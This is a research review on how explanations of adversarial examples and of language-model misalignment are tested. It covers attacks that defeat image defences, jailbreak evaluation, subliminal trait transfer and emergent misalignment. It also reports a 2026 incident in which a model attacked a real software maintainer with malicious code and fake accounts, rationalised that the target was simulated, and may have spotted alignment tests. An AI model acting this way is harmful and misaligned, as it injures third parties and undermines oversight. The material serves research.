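The middle column shows robust accuracy for networks that never trained on attacked images of the classes. The gain on CIFAR-10 is the best causal evidence that confident regions away from photographs contribute to fragility near them. But the other images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, so many of them probably resembled the test photographs. Training on the inputs around them may have worked much like ordinary adversarial training, and shrinking the region overall may not have helped. The gain on restricted ImageNet was small.

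A cleaner experiment would change the region only where it is far from photographs. A noise image is typically at least 16 from any photograph in Euclidean distance, while the L∞ budget allows a change of at most 1.74. Researchers could train an ordinary network to be unsure about noise-like images, then measure the region's dimension and run AutoAttack. If the dimension fell but robust accuracy stayed at zero, lowering the measured dimension would not be enough to make a network robust. They could also adversarially train a network while rewarding confident answers on noise. If the network remained robust with a participation ratio near 3,000, low dimension as Salvatore and colleagues measure it would not be necessary for robustness either.

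## How researchers weighed the evidence

Few experiments have directly tested two explanations of adversarial examples against each other. More often, researchers tested a single explanation by building a defence based on it. For example, if adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, moving every input back onto the manifold before classifying it should make them harmless.

### Defences as tests

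In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine methods from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Eight were defences against an attacker with full access to the network, and the ninth detected adversarial examples. Seven of the nine relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the attacker's gradient was missing, random or unusable. Attacks such as PGD therefore stalled even though adversarial examples still existed. With better attacks, the team defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

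Their main technique works against defences that clean an image before classifying it. The attacker runs the whole defence to get the network's answer but skips the cleaning step when computing the gradient. A cleaned image looks much like the original, so this gradient is accurate enough to be useful over many steps. Against randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

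Three of the defeated defences rested on explanations discussed earlier:

| Defence | Explanation behind it | Data and budget | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Networks are too linear | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Adversarial examples lie off the manifold | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Adversarial examples lie off the manifold | MNIST, L2 of about 4 | at least 70% | 55% |

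Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Goodfellow helped design it to break the linearity that he and his colleagues had described in 2014. The designers combined it with adversarial training and measured a robust accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which is less than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

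This failure is only weak evidence against the linearity hypothesis, because the encoding allows non-linear behaviour but doesn't enforce it. A network can still recover the pixel's brightness to within about a tenth by adding up the ones and zeros with equal weights. Qin and colleagues' experiments are a better test because they changed how linear a network was.

Defense-GAN is a more informative case. It uses a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images of digits, and replaces each input with the closest image the generator can make. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's images for ones that were close to a given digit but that an ordinary classifier got wrong, and they always found one. Such an image is already on the generator's manifold, the set of images it can make, so a perfect search for the closest image would return the same image, and the classifier would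 still get it wrong.

These perturbations had an average length of 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an attack that could go in any direction. In Shamir and colleagues' MNIST experiment, perturbations that stayed on the approximate manifold had to be 3.6 times as long as unrestricted ones. The two teams modelled the manifold differently, and that choice evidently has a large influence on the size of the effect.

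The real Defense-GAN kept its 55% accuracy partly because its projection was imperfect and shifted these images slightly. The result refutes, at least for this generator, the claim that a classifier is safe on any image a generator could produce. Many researchers had claimed only that most adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and the result does not settle whether that is true.

In general, a failed defence counts against an explanation only if it removed the proposed cause, and a successful defence supports the explanation only if the attack was strong enough to have exposed a failure. The two defences that Athalye and colleagues couldn't break both used adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks whatever their cause. Their results therefore gave good reason to distrust the other seven defences, but little reason to prefer one explanation over another.

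Researchers usually weren't trying to choose between explanations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists common reasons for studying defences, including security and measuring the gap between machines and people. Researchers can pursue either without knowing why ordinary networks are fragile.

### A detector and what it detected

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the ninth method in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They wanted to describe adversarial examples rather than defend against them. They assumed that adversarial examples lie just off the data manifold, where a point's nearest neighbours should come from several parts of the data. The region around an adversarial example should therefore seem to have more dimensions than the region around an ordinary image.

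Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this by how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, the local dimension is 2. If it takes in 32 times as many, the dimension is 5. The estimate from the k nearest neighbours is

LID = −1 / [ average over i of log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour. Ma and colleagues measured distances between the network's activations, calculated the LID at every layer, and trained a simple detector on the results. When they compared a random adversarial example from the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 with a random clean or noisy image, the detector gave the adversarial example the higher score 98.94% of the time. For single-step attacks the figure was 82.38%. They also attacked a version of the detector that used only one layer, by adding the LID to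 the attacker's loss, and failed on at least 95.7% of images.

Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had failed because its gradient was misleading. The gradient points towards lower LID for the image's current nearest neighbours, but those neighbours change as the image changes. Athalye and colleagues instead ignored the detector and looked for perturbations that made the classifier confidently wrong. With about half the usual L∞ budget, accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial examples as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that LID was also ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network.

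High LID may therefore be a by-product of certain attacks, as Athalye and colleagues suggested. An attack that minimises the change to the input stops just past the decision boundary, where the activations probably lie between those of two classes. A high-confidence attack continues until the activations resemble those of the wrong class, so their neighbours look ordinary.

LID was also a poor test of the theory that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of images. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, it distinguished adversarial examples only in the last, fully connected layers. But a tiny change to the pixels hardly alters an image's distances to its 20 nearest neighbours in a batch of 100, so LID was probably too coarse to show whether the image had left the manifold.

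### A controlled comparison

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, presented at the pattern-recognition conference ICPR, is a rare attempt to test several proposed causes in one study. The researchers varied one suspected cause at a time and attacked the resulting networks with FGSM:

| Suspected cause | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | The penalty on large weights | No clear effect on accuracy, clear differences in confidence |
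| Probabilities that must sum to one | Independent outputs instead of softmax | Lower confidence; higher accuracy for ε below about 0.1, lower above it |
| Both together | Output layers without linear weights | Higher accuracy, lower confidence |
| Strained connections within a class | Removed the hardest training images | More robust, slightly less accurate on clean images |
| Too many classes | Two to ten kinds of digit | Less robust with more classes |
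| Classes too close together | Three datasets with different spacing | More robust with wider spacing |

The fourth hypothesis starts from evidence that networks tend to give each class a single connected region of input space. To include an odd training image, a network may have to extend its class's region through a narrow strip of unfamiliar inputs. The researchers removed every CIFAR-10 training image that ten small networks had all consistently misclassified. As a control, they trained a network after removing the same number of images at random.

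The last experiment used three datasets of eleven classes each. The classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures in the first, ordinary ImageNet categories in the second, and brightness bands of random noise in the third. Networks were least robust on the styles and most robust on the bands, and they became less robust when the bands overlapped. The study concludes that geometry is the more direct cause, while linearity and the sum-to-one rule mostly increase the network's confidence in its wrong answers.

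Including both an easier and a harder case than ordinary photographs is a strength. The researchers point out that most papers on defences show only that reducing a supposed cause improves robustness, without checking that increasing it lowers robustness.

But several of the experiments don't isolate the cause they were meant to test. A penalty on large weights makes a network less steep, but not necessarily less linear. The new output layers use a bell-shaped function that is nearly flat far from its centre, which could have hidden the gradient that FGSM relies on. The researchers chose this weak attack because a strong one might have defeated every network and left no differences to compare, but a weak attack can also make networks seem to differ in robustness when they don't.

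The geometry experiment doesn't explain why networks are fragile on photographs that people classify easily, because its tasks differ in how robust any classifier could be. Each brightness band is about 23 levels wide, so a classifier that checks only the average brightness withstands a change of about 11 levels. In the styles dataset, a small change of colour may really turn one style into another.

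The experiments also used different networks and data, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared. The study describes the non-robust features account but doesn't test it. D_det, the dataset with wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule, provided a more direct test between explanations, because the overfitting and useful-features accounts led to different predictions about what a second network would learn from it.

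### Refuted, absorbed or dropped

Surveys mostly list the explanations without ranking them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) gives four: too much non-linearity, too much linearity, a tilted decision boundary, and features. The first two contradict each other, but the survey reports only that researchers don't unanimously accept any hypothesis. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) is more critical, and finds that many hypotheses fail to generalise and the rest often conflict.

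An explanation can also remain popular after a poor test result. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* calls linearity one of the most widely accepted reasons for adversarial examples, although its own test of linearity was inconclusive for accuracy.

Experiments have refuted some specific claims, such as the prediction that less linear networks would be safer, but the broader ideas often remain part of later explanations. Gorton and Lewis reuse the idea that many small changes add up, applying it to features inside a network, and the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues contains a boundary much like Tanay and Griffin's tilted one. Such an idea can correctly describe the geometry of adversarial examples even if it is wrong about what produces that geometry.

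Other explanations seem to have faded without a decisive test. The success of FGSM, for example, made Szegedy and colleagues' dense-pockets explanation less plausible, but nobody ruled it out. According to the 2021 survey, early papers on attacks often proposed a general cause as well, while later ones concentrated on fooling more networks more often.

### Speculation presented as explanation

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) argues that machine-learning papers often present speculation as explanation, and readers then repeat it as fact. Its main example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a network's activations during training. The technique's inventors attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", a term they never defined precisely. Another paper later called the problem "well-known". Santurkar, Tsipras,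 Ilyas and Mądry then found evidence that the explanation was wrong. They went on to propose the non-robust features account of adversarial examples.

Steinhardt also criticises his own claim, made without any experiment on dimension, that high dimensionality and many irrelevant features give an attacker more room. The claim concerned attacks on training data, but the high-dimension theories of adversarial examples appeal to a similar intuition. When researchers measured how concentrated real images are, they found that this intuition needed a good deal of qualification.

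Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. An explanation can succeed at one and fail at the other. The linearity hypothesis led to FGSM, which works, but its prediction about non-linear networks failed. A surprising prediction from the non-robust features account came true, but the robust dataset based on that account gave almost no protection at the usual L∞ budget. A successful prediction is better evidence that an explanation is true than a working method is, because a method can work for reasons its inventors didn't intend.

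Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that stricter standards could also keep unusual ideas out of print. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* notes that, to avoid criticism, researchers already tend to put their views about causes in discussion sections, where some of the boldest may be overlooked. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend labeling speculation clearly. They praise the paper that introduced dropout (randomly switching off some of a network's units during training) for confining a long comparison with sexual reproduction to a section called "Motivation".

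Lipton and Steinhardt draw on a 1964 paper by the physicist John Platt, who argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics had advanced quickly because their researchers held to particular empirical standards. Like Platt, Lipton and Steinhardt call for experiments that rule out alternative hypotheses. By that standard, showing that robustness changes along with a proposed cause isn't enough if the rival accounts predict the same change.

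### Which failures need explaining?

Most tests of these explanations measure robustness to small perturbations of a given photograph. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers used roughly this setup, often citing security as the reason. They looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to change someone else's choice of image undetectably, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture to evade a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate the visible change.

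An attacker may not need a perturbation and can submit ordinary images until the network misclassifies one. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary images, as adversarial training usually does, make this easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, then the best defence under the standard rules. When they changed only the background around each digit, leaving the digit clearly readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. In another attack they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and half the time they found an error within six tries.

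Small perturbations still need explaining, because it is strange that they work whether or not a criminal would use them. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, added a note defending such research as basic science. He and his colleagues had intended small perturbations as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. But the best solutions came from training directly on the measure of success, and they didn't carry over.

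The background attack matters when researchers use adversarial training to judge explanations. If adversarial training had removed a general cause of fragility, the network should have resisted other harmless changes too. The training may have removed only the part of the cause that shows up within the perturbation budget. An account that explains failures on both small perturbations and altered backgrounds would deserve more credit than one that explains only failures on small perturbations, but researchers have rarely compared the accounts this way.

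### Artefacts or real patterns

Researchers could agree that adversarial perturbations contain features that predict the label and still disagree about whether those features belong to the objects in the photographs or are artefacts, patterns that come from the way people collect or process the data. A viewer can learn something about the camera and the light from lens flare, for example, but the flare isn't part of the scene.

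In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner sees Ilyas and colleagues' results as a challenge to the earlier consensus, which blamed adversarial examples on overfitting to random noise. He argues that the field now urgently needs a systematic theory of artefacts.

Predictive success alone can't settle the matter. If cat and dog photographs tended to come from different cameras, traces of the camera would help a network classify new photographs from the same source, and using them would make sense if test accuracy were the only goal. The success of D_det on CIFAR-10.1 is also inconclusive, because those images came from the same large collection as the original ones. A test on photographs collected very differently would be more informative. Li and colleagues' results with networks trained without labels raise a related doubt.

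In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner also describes an older hypothesis that networks were too sensitive to fine detail. Removing noise from an image or rotating it did stop some early attacks. Researchers then got around these defences with nonsense images and meaningless patches added to normal photographs. The defences were therefore unreliable, but the hypothesis could still be right about the original attacks, because those used tiny perturbations rather than conspicuous patches.

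### Harder problems to evaluate

Much of the field has since moved from image classifiers to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this has made progress harder to measure, because attacks on language models often have no precise definition of success, no fixed limit on the attacker and no gradient to follow. Researchers had struggled to solve, or even fully explain, adversarial examples in image classifiers, where all three were available.

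A jailbreak is a text that gets a language model to produce content its developer meant to prevent. Researchers have no formal definition of harmful content, so they often use another language model to judge the output, and that model can make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack itself. It also makes little sense to limit how much a jailbreak can change the input, as ε does for image attacks. An image attack has to preserve what the picture shows, because if it turned a cat into a dog, "dog" would be the correct answer. Harmful output is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so the attacker can write anything.

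Finding the worst case is also harder with language models. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't adjust it by tiny amounts along a gradient. Rando and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Companies update their models without announcing it, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat. With image classifiers, researchers could run a stronger attack on the same network and discover that an earlier result was wrong.

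Some researchers reply that the field has finally taken on real security problems, and that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that models may have improved against typical attacks, but see little improvement in the worst case. For work aimed at scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formally defined problems like the one Goodfellow and colleagues set for images. Gilmer and colleagues had criticised that problem as unrealistic, but mainly as a guide to security. Both groups ask researchers to state whether they are pursuing security or scientific understanding.

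## How explanations of misaligned language models are tested

A language model is misaligned if it behaves in ways its developers didn't intend, for example by attacking a computer system it was never asked to touch. Since 2025, researchers have proposed rival explanations for several strange cases of misalignment, much as they did for adversarial examples. Superposition researchers could change their proposed cause of adversarial examples only in toy models. Researchers who study language models can intervene more directly, by adding or removing a direction in a full-sized model's activations, or by rewriting a fact the model has read and letting it continue.

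### Traits that pass through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned (trained further) a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model.

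The experiment resembles the one with D_det, in which a network learned to recognise real cats from perturbed photographs of other animals labelled "cat". In both, a student learns something from a teacher's output that people can't see. The D_det network classified new photographs correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about cats. But a list of numbers contains no evidence about which animal is best, so the student can only be learning about its teacher.

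The effect in images also crossed architectures, while Cloud and colleagues mostly found transfer only when teacher and student started from the same base model. They had a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose fine-tuning moves the teacher's parameters by a small step Δ from a shared starting point. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where J is the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. A student at the same starting point that takes one gradient step to imitate the new output, with squared error and learning rate η, moves by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two steps is

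Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. A student with other starting parameters has a different J, and the guarantee disappears. The argument doesn't cover the owl experiment itself, though, because a prompt changes the teacher's behaviour without moving its parameters at all.

### A single direction, or an artefact of training?

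Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, filled that gap by treating the prompt as a steering vector, a fixed direction that someone adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They measured two directions:

- The teacher's vector is its average activation with the prompt "You love cats" minus its average with a neutral prompt.
- The student's vector is its average activation after fine-tuning minus the average before.

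During fine-tuning, the student's vector moved close to the direction of the teacher's. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while it wrote numbers but kept the prompt, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire it when the prompt was dropped and only the vector was added. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed over half of its new preference. This is good evidence that the direction matters, though the rest of the effect may depend on something else.

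They also tested whether the teacher's vector predicts how well a preference passes to a student. For 16 animals, they measured how well the vector alone could make an untrained model favour the animal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between this effect and how well the preference passed to a student was 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and none of those preferences transferred. The peacock vector did have an effect, but the student learned nothing in two passes through the data. After ten passes, it had learned the preference about as strongly as the vector predicted.

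Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the same correlation in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, but it disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher favoured the animal. A strong preference may produce both an effective vector and an effective teacher. The successful prediction therefore supports the steering account less strongly than the interventions do.

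Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, blamed the training method. LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B and A are thin matrices, α scales the correction, and the rank r limits how many directions it can use. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. Before training, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves. Afterwards the figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which changes every weight freely, the effect disappeared.

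The effect also depended strongly on context. A student trained under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers at rank 8 when tested under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when tested under Qwen's default prompt. In students trained with Qwen's default prompt, Nief and colleagues could recover most of the effect by applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

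But a failure to find transfer, like a failed attack on an image classifier, doesn't rule out success under a different setting. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, using a much higher learning rate than the usual Adam optimiser needs. This refutes both the claim that subliminal learning requires LoRA and Blank and colleagues' claim that it requires an optimiser like Adam. Lawrence Feng argued in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that the effect occurs at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data. Nief and colleagues' results may still be a good description of what happens in Qwen under common settings.

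### Is a shared base model necessary?

Tang and colleagues also tested the condition that had set subliminal learning apart from learning on adversarial images. They used families of small models that differ in one respect at a time, such as their random starting weights or the order of their training data. (The publicly released models that were supposed to have different starting weights turned out not to, so the team retrained two.) They counted how many students ended up more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student, whose training numbers came from an unbiased model:

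| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training corpus only | 48% | 3.4 |
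| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia with OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would rarely put more than about 6% of students above every control, and every condition exceeded that, so some preference passed to the students in each one. A shared base model isn't necessary for this, but it makes a large difference. In Pythia, most of that difference comes from the starting weights, as the 2025 theory would suggest, but in OLMo, shared weights helped no more than a shared corpus did.

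The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, and in Pythia the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. Still, larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Adversarial examples for images also transfer poorly between networks trained by different methods, which further narrows the contrast between images and language models.

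Some of the disagreement is about where in the data the signal lies. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that Schrodi and colleagues traced it to "divergence tokens", the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Hiding those positions from the student mostly removed the transfer. In earlier experiments with larger models, shuffling the numbers across answers nearly destroyed the effect, which suggested that their order mattered. Tang and colleagues counted how often the biased teacher began an answer with each number, then built sequences from independent draws with those frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but 5% to 36% in OLMo, so the signal evidently takes different forms in different models.

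Tang and colleagues also found something close to the leakage that Goh had measured in mislabelled images. In another set of experiments, the student wrote ordinary text with no mention of animals and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which included probabilities for animal names. When the team dropped 43 spellings of animal names from the training signal, transfer fell sharply. Almost no transfer remained in one direction between Pythia models of two sizes. Transfer that seems hidden can therefore come partly from the probabilities for animal names, which filtering the text does not remove.

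Most of these accounts describe the same process at different levels. Divergence tokens are positions in the data, a steering vector is a change in activations, and Cloud and colleagues' theory concerns parameters. The accounts conflict only where someone claims a condition is necessary, and Tang and colleagues refuted several such claims in small models. Researchers also haven't settled what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student of a teacher that prefers owls may acquire the preference or just a tendency to mention owls, and that the usual test can't distinguish the two.

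### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can pass on harmful behaviour through numbers, as well as a harmless love of owls. They made the harmful teacher with a method from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In that paper, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered questions unrelated to code by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave humanity. It did so about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected and about 6% of the time on a broader set fixed in advance.

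In one control, fine-tuning on secure code didn't make the model broadly misaligned, so training on code in general wasn't the cause. In another, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. That model didn't become broadly misaligned either. The insecure code alone therefore can't be the cause, and what the exchange implies about the assistant must matter. As with D_det's fixed rule for labels, a small change to the training data separated two explanations that both fit the original result.

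Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI developed this idea in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They proposed that a model learns representations of many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious one. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after fine-tuning. One of these responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

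Subtracting the feature gives stronger evidence than adding it. If researchers push a model towards villains' dialogue, it will probably sound like a villain whether or not fine-tuning works that way. But subtraction repairs a model that became misaligned through fine-tuning alone, which suggests that fine-tuning used this feature or something downstream that depends on it. Neither intervention is enough to justify the name "toxic persona", because a feature for harmful advice in general could produce similar results.

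The OpenAI team found the feature by searching models that were already misaligned, so its activity in those models fits a known result. The feature was more useful as an early warning, because when the team mixed bad answers into good ones, it became more active at shares of bad data too low for the behavioural test to detect any misalignment. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse the misalignment. This easy reversal fits the idea that fine-tuning selects among characters the model already has, but it also fits other accounts in which the change is shallow.

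Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested a different claim in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that models fine-tuned on different data become misaligned in a similar way. They fine-tuned an open Qwen model on narrow sets of harmful advice, for example about medicine. They averaged its activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over acceptable ones to get a direction. They then removed this direction from other models, trained on different data or with larger LoRA adapters, and misalignment fell sharply in those models too. The direction came from one model and was tested on others, so the prediction could easily have failed if each dataset had produced misalignment in its own way.

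The two accounts are compatible. A sparse autoencoder feature is a direction in activation space, so the "toxic persona" feature could be the shared direction, or a large part of it, described by the text that activates it. Soligo and colleagues show that separate fine-tuned versions of a model converge on a shared direction, and the OpenAI team offers an interpretation of that direction. The accounts would conflict if, in the same model, the two directions were unrelated and removing one left the other's effect intact.

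Neither explains why a model learns to be harmful in general when giving harmful medical advice alone would fit the training data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning can produce this narrow solution if an added penalty keeps the model's answers on other subjects from changing. Without the penalty, fine-tuning produces the general solution, which fits the data with a smaller change to the model and holds up better when the researchers perturb the weights. This closely resembles the theorems on implicit bias, in which gradient descent leads to a fragile network with smaller parameters even though a robust one exists. The comparison is a proper experiment because adding the penalty changes the outcome while the narrow data stay the same.

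The 2026 work also notes that experts in a preregistered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment. Explanations therefore had to account for a result that was already known. Their best support comes from later experiments, especially those that removed a direction found in one model from other models.

### Replaying an incident with the facts changed

A more serious case began in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave several models a hacking exercise. The models had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, with open access to the internet and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine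 such runs, out of 43, to its model Claude Mythos 5.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) announced a study of why this happened. An obvious explanation was that the model had made an honest mistake about who was real.

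In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the run from the moment before the model submitted the code. In a long task, the software around a model periodically replaces the full record with a summary that the model writes for itself. The researchers edited that summary to make it look as if the model had learned different facts earlier. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or stopped it and asked it questions. Another program simulated the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

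| Change | What Mythos 5 did | What the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Replace misleading words such as "persona" in the summary | Kept attacking | The model's own labels as the whole cause |
| Add 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer is real and out of scope | Attacked in all 25 runs | Missing information |
| Ask about the attack instead of resuming the task | After about four clarifications, usually said it was out of scope and would harm a real person | Inability to work out the facts |
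| Add a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs | Complete indifference to the summary |
| Ask again after every turn of the attack | Said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated | A fixed belief that came before the attack |

The honest-mistake explanation fits these results poorly. It implies that better information should reduce the attacks, but adding up to 16 clarifications to the summary made no difference. An explicit prohibition in the summary stopped most of the attacks, though Mythos 5 still attacked 3 times in 25, which is alarming.

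Järviniemi and colleagues favour an explanation they call motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than any other model they tested. It cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have one. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign of simulation, though Anthropic had released the model that June. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

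That last pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was a real person, and anyone arguing for a false conclusion has to use bad arguments more often than someone arguing for a true one. The researchers also drew up their list of 15 bad arguments from answers they had already seen. The change over time is better evidence. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated. But another model judged what Mythos 5 had observed during that time, and found evidence against a connection to the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and evidence for one in only 1.

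One of the 16 clarifications also fits the account poorly. It stated that nothing in the simulated network used the maintainer's software, so the attack couldn't lead to the hidden data. If the model bends its reasoning towards finishing the task, this should have removed its reason to attack. Perhaps Mythos 5 didn't believe the note, or perhaps it tends to continue a plan it has already started, whether or not the plan helps. The replays all began in the middle of an attack, so it is hard to tell from them whether the model was showing this tendency or a preference for the goal.

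Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have taught the model to answer questions about harm correctly without teaching it to act on those answers during long, difficult tasks. This could operate alongside motivated reasoning. Six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question's wording. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Testing the explanation properly would require varying the alignment training, which the institute could not access.

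### When a model may know that it is a test

Unlike an image classifier, a language model may detect the experiment, which is a problem for replays. The maintainer in a replay is simulated, so model output that states this is correct. Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of replays whether the responses to its commands were fake, so this suspicion is unlikely to explain its behaviour. GPT-6 Astra raised the possibility so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left that model out of their main analysis.

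They also built 100 new scenarios to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 did so in 1% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

The low figures don't all have the same explanation. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. The newer Anthropic models usually gave the right reasons for stopping, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting a test. Researchers would need scenarios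 that the newer models don't recognise as tests, or a way to suppress the suspicion and see whether the attacks return.

### Adversarial examples as a warning

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples should worry anyone who hopes to align more powerful systems. They call these examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for alignment, because people want a network to see every possible image as they do, and over a decade of work hasn't achieved this even for small photographs. Getting a model to act on human values across every possible text and image may be harder.

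The historical evidence for this argument is stronger than the measurements, because the measured dimensions depend heavily on starting the search from noise. Researchers had a clear definition of the problem, had free access to the networks and worked hard on it, yet the best CIFAR-10 models still fail on about a quarter of attacked images. It is reasonable to expect at least as much difficulty where the goal is vaguer.

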